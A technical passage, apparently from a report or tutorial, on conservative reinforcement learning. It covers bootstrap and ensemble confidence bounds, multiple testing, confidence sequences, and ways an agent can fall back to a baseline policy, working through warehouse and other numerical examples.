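Hao and colleagues prove a more general result, for the whole distribution of errors, but only for linear functions that can represent every regression target. They also assume that the episodes are independent, which isn't true for a conservative agent because each policy depends on the results of earlier ones. So no part of this theory strictly covers a neural network that evaluates candidates on a live system.

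### How often the intervals fail

In tests on small problems, the bootstrap works well once there are enough data. Hao and colleagues tested it on Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff along one edge, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. With ten episodes, the intervals contained it too rarely. As the number of episodes increased, the share that contained it approached 90 per cent, and the intervals were much narrower than those from a method with a finite-sample guarantee. Hao and colleagues recommend the bootstrap only for more than 50 episodes.

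Kostrikov and Nachum found a similar threshold on Frozen Lake, another grid, where they tested each setting on 200 random datasets. Below 50 episodes, the intervals missed the true value far too often. To correct this, they add two copies of every record, one with a higher reward and one with a lower, before resampling. When they shifted the rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, even with few episodes, and were usually slightly too cautious.

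Both experiments used favourable data. In most of the Cliff Walking tests and all of the Frozen Lake tests, the old policy was either the target policy itself or the same policy with 10 or 20 per cent random actions, so the log covered nearly everything the target policy would do.

Results with neural networks were less reliable. Kostrikov and Nachum tested three simulated robots and found that with ten trajectories, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals often missed the true value. They also needed weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's parameters small. Without it, some intervals for fitted Q-evaluation lay entirely outside the range of their plots. They used only five random seeds, too few to check a 95 per cent interval. A method whose intervals missed the true value 20 per cent of the time would still have about a one in three chance of containing it in all five runs.

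The most precise measurement comes from a simpler problem, estimating a plain average with no regression and no missing actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bounded the average of random numbers with a long upper tail, similar to the weighted returns in importance sampling, and repeated this 100,000 times. A refined bootstrap bound failed close to the intended 5 per cent of the time at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. A bound with a full guarantee never failed, so it was far wider than necessary.

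### Ensembles

An ensemble is a cheaper alternative. The evaluator makes M estimates, each from a random subset of the stored trajectories, and the agent computes

pessimistic estimate = mean − λ · standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the M estimates disagree, and λ sets the weight given to that disagreement. Suppose five members estimate 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104. Their mean is 100 and their population standard deviation is 2.83, so the pessimistic estimate is 97.2 at λ = 1 and 85.9 at λ = 5.

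Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no theoretical confidence interval. The members share most of their data, so error rates calculated for independent estimates don't apply. If the five estimates were independent, normally distributed and right on average, the pessimistic estimate would be too high about 6 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and about 0.03 per cent at λ = 5.

The size of the subsets also matters. If the evaluator simply averaged returns, estimates from subsets with half of the data would differ by about the right amount, but estimates from subsets with 80 per cent of the data would differ by only half as much, so the same λ would give half the protection. A firm therefore has to choose λ and the subset size together, preferably on a simulated problem where it can calculate the true values.

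Kostrikov and Nachum tried an even simpler ensemble, in which every member learns from the whole dataset, and found that it gave poor intervals. Training each member on a random subset should help, but it isn't the same as bootstrapping.

### The tightening factor

Daoudi and colleagues multiply α by a tightening factor, α_r, to offset overestimates. With a baseline value of 100, α = 0.2 and no budget, the ordinary threshold is 80, so the candidate with the estimate of 85.9 passes. Setting α_r = 0.5 raises the threshold to 90, and the candidate fails.

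The candidate fails the stricter test for only one episode. The baseline runs in its place, and that episode is worth 100, 10 more than the test requires. In the next episode, the total of 185.9 exceeds the required 180, so the candidate runs.

The tightening factor leaves room for error in the evaluator's estimates. If the test succeeds at a threshold of 90 per episode, the agent still meets the original condition as long as the estimates are no more than 10 too high on average. The allowance is (1 − α_r) · α · J(π_b), which cannot exceed α · J(π_b) however small α_r is. A firm with α = 0.01 and a baseline worth 100 can therefore allow for an average overestimate of at most 1, even though the evaluator is no more accurate when the firm is more cautious.

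The same kind of error can also occur when reinforcement learning agents must keep a cost below a limit. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared such agents' cost estimates during training with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Two established methods consistently underestimated the cost, so dangerous actions looked safe. Underestimating a cost is the counterpart of overestimating a reward, and later estimates build on the error.

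Gao and colleagues reduce the error by remembering unsafe states and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. They adjust the size of this cost according to how far recent estimates were from the costs that followed. A conservative agent could similarly adjust α_r using the returns of the candidates it has approved, which would be better than keeping it fixed.

### Members that agree and are wrong

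The members of an ensemble can agree closely and all be wrong. If a lucky run of customers raised the returns in the log, most subsets include some of those customers. If the type of network can't represent the true values, no member can. Suppose the candidate in the example is really worth 70. The five estimates still agree closely, and λ would have to exceed 10.6 to bring the pessimistic estimate below 70.

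As a rough example, suppose the members share an error with a standard deviation of 10, and each has a separate error with a standard deviation of 3. The agent measures a spread of only about 3. The pessimistic estimate is then too high about 38 per cent of the time at λ = 1, and about 7 per cent at λ = 5. So even a λ of 5, which would seem excessive for independent members, can be too small when the members share an error.

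Ensemble members that start from different random parameters or use networks of different sizes can expose errors that come from a particular network. Like a mix of evaluation methods, they don't help with errors in the data they share.

### Missing coverage

Both methods measure *sampling noise*, which is how much the estimate would change with a different draw of similar data. They don't measure the error from actions missing from the data. In the two-step example from the previous section, the log had no record of action b, so every resample also lacks b. If the regression assigns b a value of 5 because b resembles a, it will do so on nearly every resample. The bootstrap then gives a small margin around 7, although the correct answer could be as low as 4.5.

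Randomly initialised networks often give different estimates for actions missing from their training data, so the spread of an ensemble's estimates may give some warning of error. The warning isn't reliable, because similar networks can extrapolate in similar ways.

Kostrikov and Nachum analyse a more systematic approach, which blends the data with a *prior*, an assumed reward and next state for every action. For rewards, the formula is

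r = (p · r_data + κ · r_prior) / (p + κ)

Here p is the share of the data with that state and action, and κ controls the weight of the prior. With a prior reward of 0 and κ = 0.01, an action that makes up 1 per cent of the data and has an average reward of 8 gets a blended reward of 4. An action that never appears gets the prior reward of 0. With this change, the bootstrap is asymptotically valid regardless of coverage, but its interval is for the blended value, not the true one. Kostrikov and Nachum say that weight decay in a neural network has a similar effect, with a prior that depends on the network's structure.

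An agent could use a low prior, so that missing data lower the candidate's estimate. The obvious choice for the warehouse is the lowest possible monthly profit, −22. In the extreme case, an agent that assumed this profit for all twelve months of the fill-to-six policy would estimate −264 and need the budget from 37 baseline years for a single trial at α = 0.1.

A firm that knows its prices and stock rules can do far better here, because that knowledge makes up for the missing records, which resampling cannot do. The baseline's records show how often customers want zero, one, two or three items, and how often they want four or more. The worst assumption for the fill-to-six policy is that "four or more" always means exactly four. Under that assumption, and with the demand used earlier, the policy still earns 7.68 a month, or about 92 a year, which is above the required 86.4. Leaving aside the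 opening stock and the sampling noise in the demand figures, the candidate would pass without any budget.

### The same data choose and judge the candidate

Like COPTIMIST, the deep version uses the same data to choose its candidates and to evaluate them. Suppose the learner compares 20 candidates that are all worth 80, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 20 estimates is about 99 on average. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but choosing the highest favors candidates whose values were overestimated.

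Thomas and colleagues point out that if two policies each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a safety test, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can be as high as 10 per cent. Their algorithm therefore uses a *held-out test*. It uses one fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate that it predicts will pass, then tests that candidate once on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of trying the next best.

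*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) extends this to repeated rounds. Its framework, CEOPL, collects new trajectories in every round, adds some to the training data and uses the others for a bootstrap test. In a version of MountainCar, each round used 20 trajectories for training and 280 for the test. One learning method produced a policy that passed in the fourth round, after the framework had used 80 trajectories for training and 1,120 for testing.

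The tests also showed why a lower bound is worthwhile. Some of the plain estimates in MountainCar were above the true values, while the bootstrap bounds exceeded them no more often than the permitted 5 per cent. With importance sampling, however, the bound was safe but so low that it never showed an improvement over the old policy, even when there was one.

A fixed dataset makes repeated tests harder. Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied CEOPL to hospital records of patients with sepsis. The test set was too small to divide between rounds, so they reused it each time, which they acknowledge weakens the confidence level. The learned treatment policy scored slightly higher than the doctors' policy by the plain importance sampling estimate, but not by the lower bound.

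Researchers have since applied held-out tests to the training of language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) divide the prompts into two sets. They train a model on the first set to give helpful answers while keeping a harm score below a limit. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and a second model scores each answer for harm. The algorithm returns the trained model only if an upper bound on the average score is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

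The bound comes from Student's t-test, which adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. If the average score is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the 95 per cent upper bound is about −0.02 with 1,000 answers and +0.02 with 400, so the same model would pass the larger test but fail the smaller one. The algorithm inflates this margin during training, because a model that only just meets the limit on the training prompts would often fail the final test.

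Unlike a conservative agent, Chittepu and colleagues can let the candidate answer as many prompts as they like before anyone uses it, so they don't need off-policy evaluation and have no problem with coverage. Their guarantee, though, applies to the harm model's scores, so the test misses any kind of harm that the harm model fails to detect. They report that their method produced safe models with high probability in tests with three models of up to about three billion parameters.

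| Method | Data that choose the candidate | Data that judge it | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daoudi and colleagues | All stored episodes | The same episodes | The baseline runs for one episode |
| Thomas and colleagues | One fifth of the trajectories | The other four fifths, once | No new policy |
| Abdelwahed and colleagues, MountainCar | 20 new trajectories per round, plus earlier ones | 280 new trajectories per round | Another round with more data |
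| Chittepu and colleagues | One set of prompts | A held-out set of prompts | No new model, or the base model |

A conservative agent could also set aside some of its episodes for testing, but with the split that Thomas and colleagues use, the learner would see only 20 of the first 100 episodes. The agent tests before every episode, so it can't collect a fresh test set each time. It could instead keep each candidate for a block of, say, 50 episodes and test only at the start of each block. The agent would learn more slowly, but it would use each test set for only one decision.

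### Two hundred bounds

Even with perfectly calibrated bounds, an agent that computes enough of them will get some wrong. If 200 independent bounds each fail 5 per cent of the time, about ten fail on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 29,000. The guarantee in Daoudi and colleagues' theorem for COPTIMIST covers the whole run, which is much stronger than a 5 per cent failure rate for each bound.

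*Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a statement about an algorithm that repeats its safety test. The original paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of at least one error, however many times the test ran. The correct limit is kδ for k tests, which reaches 100 per cent after 20 tests when δ = 0.05. The limit would be 64 per cent if the tests were independent, but they share data, and Thomas leaves open whether 64 per cent still holds as a limit.

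The conservative condition tolerates more error because it sums the values of many episodes. Suppose ten of the 200 bounds are too high by 5 each and the other 190 are too low by 10 each. The sum of the bounds is still 1,850 below the sum of the true values, so the test remains safe. Errors offset each other this way only if they are largely independent. A network that overestimates one ambitious policy will probably overestimate the next one too, and then the errors add up.

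The test also selects for errors. Suppose 90 out of 100 candidates are worse than the threshold, ten are better, and the agent has no budget. If 5 per cent of the bad candidates and half of the good ones pass, the agent approves an average of 4.5 bad candidates and five good ones. Nearly half of the approved candidates are then bad, although each bound has only a 5 per cent failure rate. The problem is worst early on, when most of the learner's proposals are poor.

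To account for repeated tests, COPTIMIST allows a smaller chance of failure in each successive episode. In a simplified form of its schedule, the allowed chance in episode k is δ/(1.645 · k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches 1.645, these chances add up to at most δ over any number of episodes. Daoudi and colleagues give no such schedule for their deep version, and using one with the bootstrap would be difficult. With δ = 0.05, the allowed chance of failure in episode 200 is less than one in a million, so the agent would need more than a million resamples to estimate the quantile. An ensemble could use a larger λ, but the method does not determine how much larger it should be.

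### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with probability 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of observations is chosen in advance. Someone who recomputes a 95 per cent interval for an average after every observation indefinitely will almost certainly get one that misses the true value. With a confidence sequence, the agent can check the interval after every episode and stop at any time, and the guarantee still holds.

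The price is a wider margin. Suppose returns vary around the policy's value with a normal distribution and a known standard deviation σ. The schedule of shrinking allowances then gives the following bound, which holds for every k at once with probability 1 − δ:

sum of values ≥ sum of returns − σ · √(2k · ln(1.645 · k²/δ))

With σ = 10, δ = 0.05 and k = 200, the margin is about 751, or 3.8 per episode. An ordinary 95 per cent lower bound would subtract only 1.2 per episode. More refined sequences have narrower margins, but still wider than that of an ordinary interval.

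Confidence sequences don't require independent episodes, so the agent may choose each policy based on earlier results. But each observation must be right on average, given everything before it, and the user must have some limit on how extreme the observations can be. If the firm knows only that returns lie between 0 and 200, a similar calculation gives a margin of about 7,500 after 200 episodes. With a baseline worth 100 and α = 0.1, the permitted loss is only 2,000 by then, and it doesn't match the margin until about 4,000 episodes.

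Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't meet the first requirement because it produces a single estimate from all the data, and that estimate can be biased. Importance sampling can meet the requirement if the agent fixes the candidate before collecting the data and knows the old policies' action probabilities, but its large weights make the margin wide.

The returns of past episodes meet the requirement, because the agent chooses each policy before its episode begins. An agent could use the actual returns for past episodes, subtract a single margin given by a confidence sequence, and use the evaluator only for the next candidate. In the design of Daoudi and colleagues, the evaluator also estimates the values of past policies. If it overestimates each of them by 15, the error in the total is 3,000 after 200 episodes and keeps growing. With actual returns, an overestimate affects the test for only one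 episode, after which the candidate's actual return replaces it. The agent would still run some bad candidates, but it would soon detect that its budget was shrinking.

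## When and how the agent falls back to the baseline

Before each episode, the agent uses its estimates to decide whether to fall back to the baseline. The test has three steps, where L is the pessimistic estimate for the candidate.

1. The agent adds up the estimated values of the policies that have run and subtracts (1 − α) J(π_b) for every episode so far. The result is the estimated budget.
2. It adds L and subtracts (1 − α) J(π_b) for the coming episode.
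3. If the result is negative, the baseline runs. Otherwise, the candidate runs.

Suppose the baseline is worth 100, α = 0.1, the estimated budget is 15 and L = 70. The result, 15 + 70 − 90 = −5, is negative, so the agent runs the baseline. That episode adds 10 to the budget, which raises the result to 5, so the same candidate passes before the next episode.

If the firm knows J(π_b), it should add that value to the sum for each baseline episode, as the algorithms of Wu and colleagues and Garcelon and colleagues do. The test that Daoudi and colleagues print uses the pessimistic estimate for every policy, including the baseline, although their regret proof uses J(π_b). If the baseline's pessimistic estimate is 94, a fallback adds 4 to the budget instead of 10. If the estimate is below 90, every fallback reduces the budget.

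The pseudocode for the DQN version is also easy to misread. It calculates the candidate's estimate and, if the candidate fails the test, replaces the candidate with the baseline, but it has no line that replaces the estimate. A programmer who kept the candidate's estimate of 70 for an episode in which the baseline ran would subtract 20 from the budget at every fallback, and a candidate with L = 70 would never pass.

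### How long a candidate waits

With an empty budget, n baseline episodes build up n · α J(π_b). The candidate passes when this covers the gap between L and the requirement, so the wait is

n = ((1 − α) J(π_b) − L) / (α J(π_b))

rounded up to a whole number. With J(π_b) = 100 and α = 0.1, the wait is nine episodes for L = 0 and two for L = 70. A candidate with L of 90 or more doesn't wait at all.

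Running the candidate uses up the budget, and the agent has to wait again. If L stays the same, the candidate's long-run share of episodes is α J(π_b) / (J(π_b) − L), which is one in ten for L = 0 and one in three for L = 70.

Under this formula, fallback can become permanent if L can fall without limit, because L may then drop faster than the budget grows. Suppose the learner keeps training on the baseline's data and its candidates drift further from those data, so that L drops by 12 with every episode. The budget grows by only 10, so the agent never leaves the baseline. If L can't fall below some fixed number, the wait has an upper limit, and every candidate eventually runs. Wu and colleagues ensure this by raising any negative lower bound to zero, which is valid because they assume that no arm has a negative mean reward.

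A floor at the lowest possible value is better than a cap on the margin of error because the floor can't exceed the true value, so the guarantee still holds. In the hill-climbing experiment, Daoudi and colleagues capped the margin at 20 and gave up their guarantee. In the standard version of that task, the car loses at most 0.1 per step for the force it uses, as long as its actions stay within the permitted range, so no policy can be worth less than −30 over 300 steps. With the baseline worth 17 and α = 0.5, a floor of −30 limits the wait to five episodes, however wide the margin is.

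Daoudi and colleagues remark that if the baseline is already optimal, no candidate passes once α is small enough. With a floor on L, this is true only of runs that end before a candidate can pass. At α = 0.001 and L = 0, a candidate can pass only after 999 episodes, which may well be longer than the firm intends to run the system.

### When the baseline's value is unknown

A firm may have too few records to know what its baseline is worth. The agent then has only a range for J(π_b), say from 94 to 106. Daoudi and colleagues use the upper end of the range to set the requirement, while the policies that have run enter the sum at their lower ends. A baseline episode therefore changes the budget by

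94 − 0.9 × 106 = −1.4

Each fallback lowers the estimated budget, although it adds 10 to the true one. The estimate stops falling once the range is narrow enough, and new baseline episodes help to narrow it. For a baseline worth about 100, the range must extend no more than 5.3 either side at α = 0.1, and no more than 0.5 at α = 0.01. If the width shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, getting from 6 to 0.5 takes about 143 times as much data. Garcelon and colleagues also bound the two sides separately. They call the approach very pessimistic and suggest that better strategies may exist.

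Wu and colleagues had already published one for bandits. The same unknown number appears on both sides of the condition, so it can't be 94 on one side and 106 on the other. They collect all the baseline terms first and apply the bound afterwards. After n baseline episodes, the test for the first candidate becomes

L + (n − (1 − α)(n + 1)) · J(π_b) ≥ 0

With α = 0.1, the factor in front of J(π_b) is 0.1n − 0.9. While this factor is negative, the worst case is the highest possible baseline value, 106. For L = 70, the worst-case result is −4.2 after two baseline episodes and +6.4 after three, so the agent must wait three episodes. For L = 0, the factor reaches zero after nine episodes, and the candidate then passes whatever the baseline's value. Not knowing that value lengthens the wait for L = 70 from two episodes to three, but the wait for L = 0 is nine either way.

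Wu and colleagues' published formula always uses the upper bound, but when the factor is positive, the worst case is the lower bound. This is harmless in their setting, because the agent always meets the condition when the factor is positive and no mean reward is negative. The mistake matters when returns can be negative. For example, after 20 baseline episodes the factor is 1.1, so a candidate with L = −110 meets the condition if the baseline's value is 106 but fails it if the value is 94. An agent in such a system should use whichever bound gives the lower result.

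Their regret bound hardly changes when the default arm's value is unknown, and the difference is that a constant of 6 in one term becomes 7. In their simulations, the version that had to learn the value did only slightly worse than the one that was given it.

A firm can also state the requirement as a fixed amount. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a per-episode condition. With a fixed requirement of 90 per episode, the cumulative test needs only the lower bound of 94, so each fallback adds 4. The waits are 23 episodes for L = 0 and five for L = 70. They are longer than with the grouped terms because nothing cancels, but the firm knows exactly how much money it can lose.

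### Old estimates or new ones

The estimated budget includes every policy that has run. The agent can keep each policy's original estimate or evaluate the policy again with the latest data. The general algorithm of Daoudi and colleagues evaluates all past policies again before each episode. The pseudocode for the DQN version evaluates only the new candidate and keeps the original estimates for the rest, and the regret proof for COPTIMIST also sums the original estimates.

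Repeated evaluation takes about 2 million fits over 200 episodes, with a new policy each episode and 100 bootstrap fits per policy. If the agent keeps the old estimates, it needs only 20,000. At one second per fit, that is 23 days compared with less than six hours.

But the old estimates were made before the policies ran, when the data about them were poorest. Suppose a candidate worth 110 runs with L = 70, and data from that episode raise the estimate to 95. An agent that keeps the old estimate instead of evaluating the candidate again permanently loses 25 in budget, as much as two and a half baseline episodes would add.

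New estimates can also be lower than the old ones. If 50 past episodes had estimates of 95 each, they contributed 250 to the budget. If the evaluator lowers those estimates to 88, the episodes contribute −100, and the agent may already have violated the condition. It then has to run the baseline ten times to bring the budget back to zero.

Garcelon and colleagues say that re-evaluating past policies improves the agent's performance but breaks their proof of the regret bound. The safety argument still holds if all the confidence bounds hold at all times, because the budget is then still a valid lower bound. Wu and colleagues recalculate every arm's bound in every round and still have a regret proof, because an arm's bound depends only on how often the agent has played that arm. But in a larger problem, a policy's bound depends on what all the other policies visited.

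If all the bounds hold, the agent could also keep the highest lower bound it has calculated for each policy, so that a new estimate never reduces the budget. But if the evaluator's estimates are sometimes too high, this would preserve the worst overestimates. Occasional re-evaluation, which Garcelon and colleagues mention as an option, seems a more sensible compromise for a neural network.

Using observed returns for past episodes avoids this choice. Wu and colleagues do so in a bandit setting where the default arm gives a fixed, known reward but the rewards of the other arms can change arbitrarily. Their regret bound is worse in this setting because the extra term grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). With αμ₀ = 0.05, the factor is 400 instead of 20. They leave open whether this is due to the algorithm, the proof or the problem itself.

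For a condition on values, the agent needs the margin from a confidence sequence only for episodes in which a candidate ran, because it can count baseline episodes at their known value. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, the margin on the candidates' total return is 26 after one candidate episode and 127 after ten. A first return of 110 then counts as 84, which is better than the original estimate of 70. Ten returns that average 110 count as about 97 each. The agent needs no further fits for past policies, so the total stays at 20,000.

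### Mixing the baseline and the candidate

When the condition must hold in each episode, running the baseline for more years doesn't help the warehouse agent, because those years add neither budget nor data about full shelves. StepMix, the main algorithm of Li and colleagues, therefore builds policies that combine the baseline with a candidate policy.

StepMix first finds an optimistic policy in a similar way to CUCBVI. It then considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, for every h from zero to the length of the episode. It calculates a lower bound on each policy's value and picks the smallest h for which the bound reaches the required value γ. If the bound for h = 0 reaches γ, the agent follows the optimistic policy from the start.

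Otherwise, StepMix goes slightly further and mixes the policy that just passes with its neighbour that just fails. These two differ in only one step. For example, suppose γ is 90, following the baseline for nine months gives a lower bound of 94, and following it for eight gives 86. The probability of the riskier choice is

ρ = (94 − 90) / (94 − 86) = 0.5

The manager follows the baseline for eight months, tosses a coin in the ninth to decide which policy sets the order, and follows the optimistic policy for the last three. The lower bound for the mixture is exactly 90. Exploration tends to start near the end of the episode, when a mistake can affect only the few remaining steps.

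If no policy's lower bound reaches γ, not even the baseline's, StepMix runs the baseline anyway. This assumes that the baseline's true value is above γ. The algorithm also needs a table of states and actions, and its analysis assumes known rewards. If fitted Q-evaluation replaced the table, the agent would have to evaluate 13 policies before each warehouse episode and 301 before each episode of a 300-step task.

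EpsMix, the second algorithm in the paper, tosses the coin once, before the episode, and follows the chosen policy throughout. With a lower bound of 100 for the baseline, 70 for the candidate and γ = 90, the candidate runs with probability one third. This is the same share as in the cumulative test, but the agent doesn't have to wait before first trying the candidate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is less cautious than StepMix, because the chosen policy may be worth less than γ. A firm can therefore still be harmed by a bad episode, even though the average over both outcomes of the toss meets γ.

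They prove that StepMix's regret grows no faster than that of the best unconstrained algorithms, apart from an added term that depends on the number of episodes only through logarithms. They compare the main part of this term with a lower bound for the cumulative condition and say that the two match up to a constant, but the ratio is 1 + Δ_b/κ, where κ is the permitted loss per episode and Δ_b is the gap between the best policy and the baseline. In the warehouse, this ratio is about 3 at a slack of 0.1 and about 20 at a slack of 0.01. It isn't clear how much of it comes from the stricter condition and how much from a loose bound.

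The experiments are very small. On a random problem with five states, five actions and three steps, both algorithms reached the optimal policy in ten trials without violating the condition, while an unconstrained algorithm violated it in early episodes. On a smaller problem, Li and colleagues compared their two algorithms with two methods for general cost constraints, DOPE and OptPess-LP. DOPE left the baseline first but had much higher regret. OptPess-LP stayed on the baseline for the whole run, despite a proof that it learns.

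Li and colleagues also consider a firm that has records of its baseline but no explicit rule, perhaps because a manager orders by experience. The agent learns a baseline from the records and falls back to it. In their theorem, the number of recorded episodes required grows with the fifth power of the episode's length. For the warehouse, this is more than 100 million years of records, leaving out constants and logarithms. In their tests, which used three-step episodes, 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes were enough.

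### Replacing the baseline with a better one

The agent can fall back to a policy other than the original baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest playing whichever arm has the highest lower bound. If an earlier candidate has a lower bound of 104, for example, each fallback to it adds 14 to the budget instead of 10, and the wait for L = 0 drops from nine episodes to seven. They expect this to work better in practice but argue that it improves regret by at most a constant factor. In the deep version, the firm would also be replacing a policy it knows from long use with one it trusts only because of the evaluator's estimate. It should do so only after the new policy has run often enough for its returns to confirm that estimate.

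Finding a better fallback matters more under a per-episode condition. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an agent that must keep its expected costs below given limits in every episode. Before each episode, the agent tosses a coin with

probability of the baseline = (w − limit) / (w − b)

where w is a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost and b is an upper bound on the baseline's cost. If the limit is 10, w is 18 and b is 8, the baseline runs with probability 0.8. If b is only 2, the probability falls to 0.5. A baseline that stays further below the limit leaves more room for exploration.

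Their algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore first looks for a policy with a wide safety margin, using the original baseline to stay within the limits during the search. It then makes that policy the new baseline. Let d be the margin of the original baseline, ρ the widest margin that any policy can achieve, and T the number of episodes. Zuo and Stradi prove that, leaving out constants and the size of the problem, regret grows as √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √T/d if the agent keeps the original baseline. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, these expressions are 2,200 and 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the first expression by more than logarithmic factors. The result is for problems with finitely many states and actions, but it suggests that a firm with a barely acceptable baseline should look for a safer one before a more profitable one.

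### Falling back only where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) is an offline method that decides whether to fall back to the baseline separately for each state and action. If an action appears in the data for a state fewer times than a chosen threshold, the new policy gives it the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

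Suppose the baseline orders two items 50 per cent of the time, four items 40 per cent and six items 10 per cent. The estimated values of these orders are 10, 15 and 40, but there are only three records of an order of six. This is below the threshold of 20 records, so SPIBB does not use the estimate of 40. It keeps the probability of ordering six at the baseline's 10 per cent and orders four the other 90 per cent of the time.

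SPIBB needs a baseline that sometimes varies its actions in the same state. The warehouse's baseline always places the same order in a given state, so the data contain no other orders for that state and SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged. SPIBB also never takes a rare action more often than the baseline does, so it can't explore by itself. In the conservative design, it would fit better as the learning agent, because its candidates would stay close to the data and therefore have a high L. With continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so SPIBB needs a measure of similarity instead of simple counts.

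### Switching during an episode

A test run before the episode can't stop a candidate that starts to fail in the second month. Control engineers have long used fallbacks that can take over at any moment. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover the system.

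Rotman, Schapira and Tamar applied a similar idea to video streaming in 2020. A learned policy chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of video. The system switches to a simple rule based on how much video is buffered if network conditions look unfamiliar or if several trained copies of the policy disagree. It can switch at almost any time because a bad choice causes a stall or a blurred picture but no lasting damage.

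In other systems, a late switch to the baseline cannot prevent failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, work with a simulated drone and a pole balanced on a cart, where some states lead irreversibly to a crash or a fall. They object that an earlier method assumes an emergency stop that resets the system, which neither task has, and doing nothing also leads to failure in both tasks.

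A safety policy is first trained in simulation, and then a second policy explores. At each step, the agent estimates the risk that the safety policy could no longer prevent a failure. If that risk is too high even when the safety policy acts next, the safety policy takes over. The exploring policy regains control only when its next action is safe enough by a second threshold. The risk estimate depends on the worst outcomes, not the average. For example, if nine out of ten equally likely outcomes are 100 and the other is 0, the average is 90, but the average of the worst tenth is 0.

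Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found a problem with measuring safety by the time needed to return to a safe position. This time is finite in states that allow recovery and infinite in the others, but a neural network is continuous and smooths over the jump, so states just past the edge look recoverable. They add a second estimate, based on how close the system comes to failure. They report that mistakes fell to a minimum, but they offer no theoretical guarantee. They also assume that the system behaves the same way wherever it is, so that a safety policy from simulation also works in new places.

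A firm could combine this with the conservative test by treating the candidate and its switching rule as a single policy. Suppose the candidate's return is 120 in nine episodes out of ten and zero in the tenth, for an average of 108. If the switch raises the return in the bad episode to 80, the average rises to 116. The evaluator then has to evaluate the combined policy, and the state description has to include whether the candidate or the baseline is in control.

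| Form of fallback | When the agent chooses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative test of Daoudi and colleagues | Before each episode | A system that can survive a bad episode |
| StepMix | Before each episode, with a switch at a set step | A baseline above the threshold, and lower bounds for many policies |
| EpsMix; Zuo and Stradi | By a coin toss before each episode | A firm that cares about the average over coin tosses |
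| SPIBB | In each state, from the number of records | A baseline that varies its actions |
| Simplex; Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | At every step | A warning that comes early enough for the fallback to recover |

### A baseline that cannot recover

Every form of fallback depends on the baseline still working when it takes over. On a system that never resets, a candidate policy may leave the system in a state from which the baseline can't recover. In their proof for CUCRL2, Garcelon and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

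The effect on the test can be worse than a slow recovery. Suppose a subscription service earns 100 a week under its baseline, and a candidate drives away a fifth of the subscribers. The baseline now earns 80, but the agent still counts it as 100, so it adds 10 to the estimated budget every week while the true budget falls by 10. Nine weeks after the fallback, the estimated budget has risen by 90 and the true budget has fallen by 90. The increase is enough for a candidate with L = 0, so the agent deploys another risky candidate on a system that the last one damaged.

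The firm can detect this by recording the baseline's actual returns and comparing the returns from episodes run after a candidate with those from episodes run after the baseline. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, five episodes of each kind are usually enough to detect a drop of 20 in the average return. The check comes too late to stop the first candidate, but it can stop the next one.

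### A baseline that has gone stale

The baseline's value can also fall for reasons unrelated to the candidate, such as a change in customers' tastes. If it falls from 100 to 85 and the agent doesn't detect the change, each fallback adds 10 to the estimated budget, even though the firm earns 5 less than the 90 it wanted to secure. If better market conditions instead raise the baseline's value to 130 and the agent again misses the change, it can keep running a policy worth 90 and pass every test, although the firm earns 31 per cent less than it would under the old rule.

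This problem gets worse as learning succeeds. Once the candidates pass easily, the baseline no longer runs, and the firm can find out what it would earn now only by running it regularly. In the warehouse, using the baseline instead of the best policy in every twentieth episode lowers profit by 18 once in 20 years, a loss of less than 1 per cent. But with a standard deviation of 10, estimating the baseline's value to within about 4 takes 25 baseline episodes, or 500 episodes in total.

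The theory for changing environments doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues let the rewards of all other arms change arbitrarily but keep the default arm's reward fixed. Zuo and Stradi let the losses the agent minimizes change arbitrarily, but the costs in their safety constraints come from a fixed distribution. In both cases, the agent can rely on the baseline because the assumptions ensure that the baseline stays safe.

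### Harm that the reward leaves out

Harm that doesn't reduce the reward can't trigger a fallback, and a policy that raises profit by causing such harm passes the test more easily than the baseline does. The firm may have chosen its baseline partly because it avoids such harm, but the agent's only information about the baseline is how much it earns.

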